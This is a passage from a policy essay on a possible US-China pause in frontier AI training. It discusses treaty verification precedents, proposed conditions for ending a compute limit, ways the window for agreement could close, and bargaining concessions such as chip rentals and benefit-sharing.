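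The nuclear precedents are somewhat encouraging. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors outside one in Votkinsk, for more than a decade. But missiles are easier to monitor than AI models, because they are large and nobody can copy them over the internet. The precedent from chemical weapons is less encouraging. The convention that bans them lets members demand an inspection of any site, but in 1998 Congress allowed the president to refuse one that might threaten national security. No member has ever demanded such an inspection. Legislators could likewise insist on weakening a compute treaty's most important check before approving it.

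### How a pause would end

Governments would be more willing to enter a pause if they knew how they could leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single member. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members do not recognize its withdrawal.

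Finke recommends that a limit on training compute last five years. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the pact by two years or end it. Any member could leave after "extraordinary events" by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider started building one.

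The conditions for ending a pause would be hard to write. An expert council might judge the risk more accurately than politicians, but governments would resist giving up the decision. A rule that relaxed the limit after a long period without AI accidents would be easier to check, but someone could deliberately cause an accident to prolong the pause. A fixed date is the simplest option, although Finke notes that developers could spend the last months preparing to race.

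Five years is more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's example, and would cost companies much more than a short pause. If investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, a five-year delay reduces the present value of those profits by 38 percent, compared with 9 percent for a one-year delay. An 18-month agreement, renewable if monitoring had become cheaper, would address both problems better, but every renewal would give opponents in both capitals another chance to end it.

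### Whether the chance to agree is disappearing

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Smugglers could spread chips too widely for anyone to find them. New methods could let developers train a model across many small, unmonitored clusters. Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

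The biggest problem for an agreement would be a dangerous model that had already been built. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted, so a government that had built such a model could not convince its rival that the model was gone.

Barnett rates most of the technical losses as difficult or almost impossible to reverse, but considers company lobbying and governments' refusal of inspections reversible. This is the best part of the argument, because it means governments could agree to act only when it is too late. A disaster in 2029 might persuade both governments to accept inspections they reject today, but by then there could be too many hidden chips for inspections to work.

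The argument is less useful for deciding when to pause. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so campaigners could call any year the last chance. The argument does support cheap preparations, such as tracking chips and researching ways to monitor them, which would be valuable even if governments never paused.

Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking machines, which would help keep production in a few places where inspectors could watch it but could also make an agreement harder to reach. Asia Times reports a consensus in China that more controls will push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If they succeed, inspectors will have more factories to watch in China, which will have less reason to trust Washington.

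### What the two countries could offer each other

The most obvious thing for China to demand in return for accepting inspections is access to American chips. Nvidia would like this deal, so a powerful opponent of a pause might become a supporter. But giving China the chips would weaken the agreement. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Also, if the AI Overwatch Act passes with the defense bill, Trump could not offer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

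Renting chips to China would be safer than selling them. Chinese companies could use American or neutral data centers under inspection, and the owner could cut off their access the day China broke the agreement. Beijing would dislike relying on access that the owner could cut off, although it might accept this for hospitals and universities.

The countries could also share the benefits of AI, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped China and India pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Gan's formulas suggest that even a modest payment could make an agreement last longer. For example, the leader could promise the follower 0.2 on Gan's scale, about 13 percent of what the leader gains from the pause, but only if the follower complies to the end. The follower would then have less reason to cheat, and the agreement could last until about month 26 instead of month 18.9.

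The payment also makes cheating more attractive to the leader, because the leader gains less from the pause. If the time available to respond to a breakout by the leader also shrank, the same payment would make the agreement fail after about two months. A payment that the leader loses little by making, such as sharing medical discoveries or safety research, would avoid most of this problem.

Trump and Xi are already bargaining over other issues. In September they agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Lower tariffs would not help China train a model, and either country could raise them again if the other cheated. Unlike chip sales, they would also give farmers and exporters a reason to support an AI agreement. A concession on Taiwan might be worth more to Beijing than any of these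 concessions, but the treaty would probably then lose its majority in the Senate.
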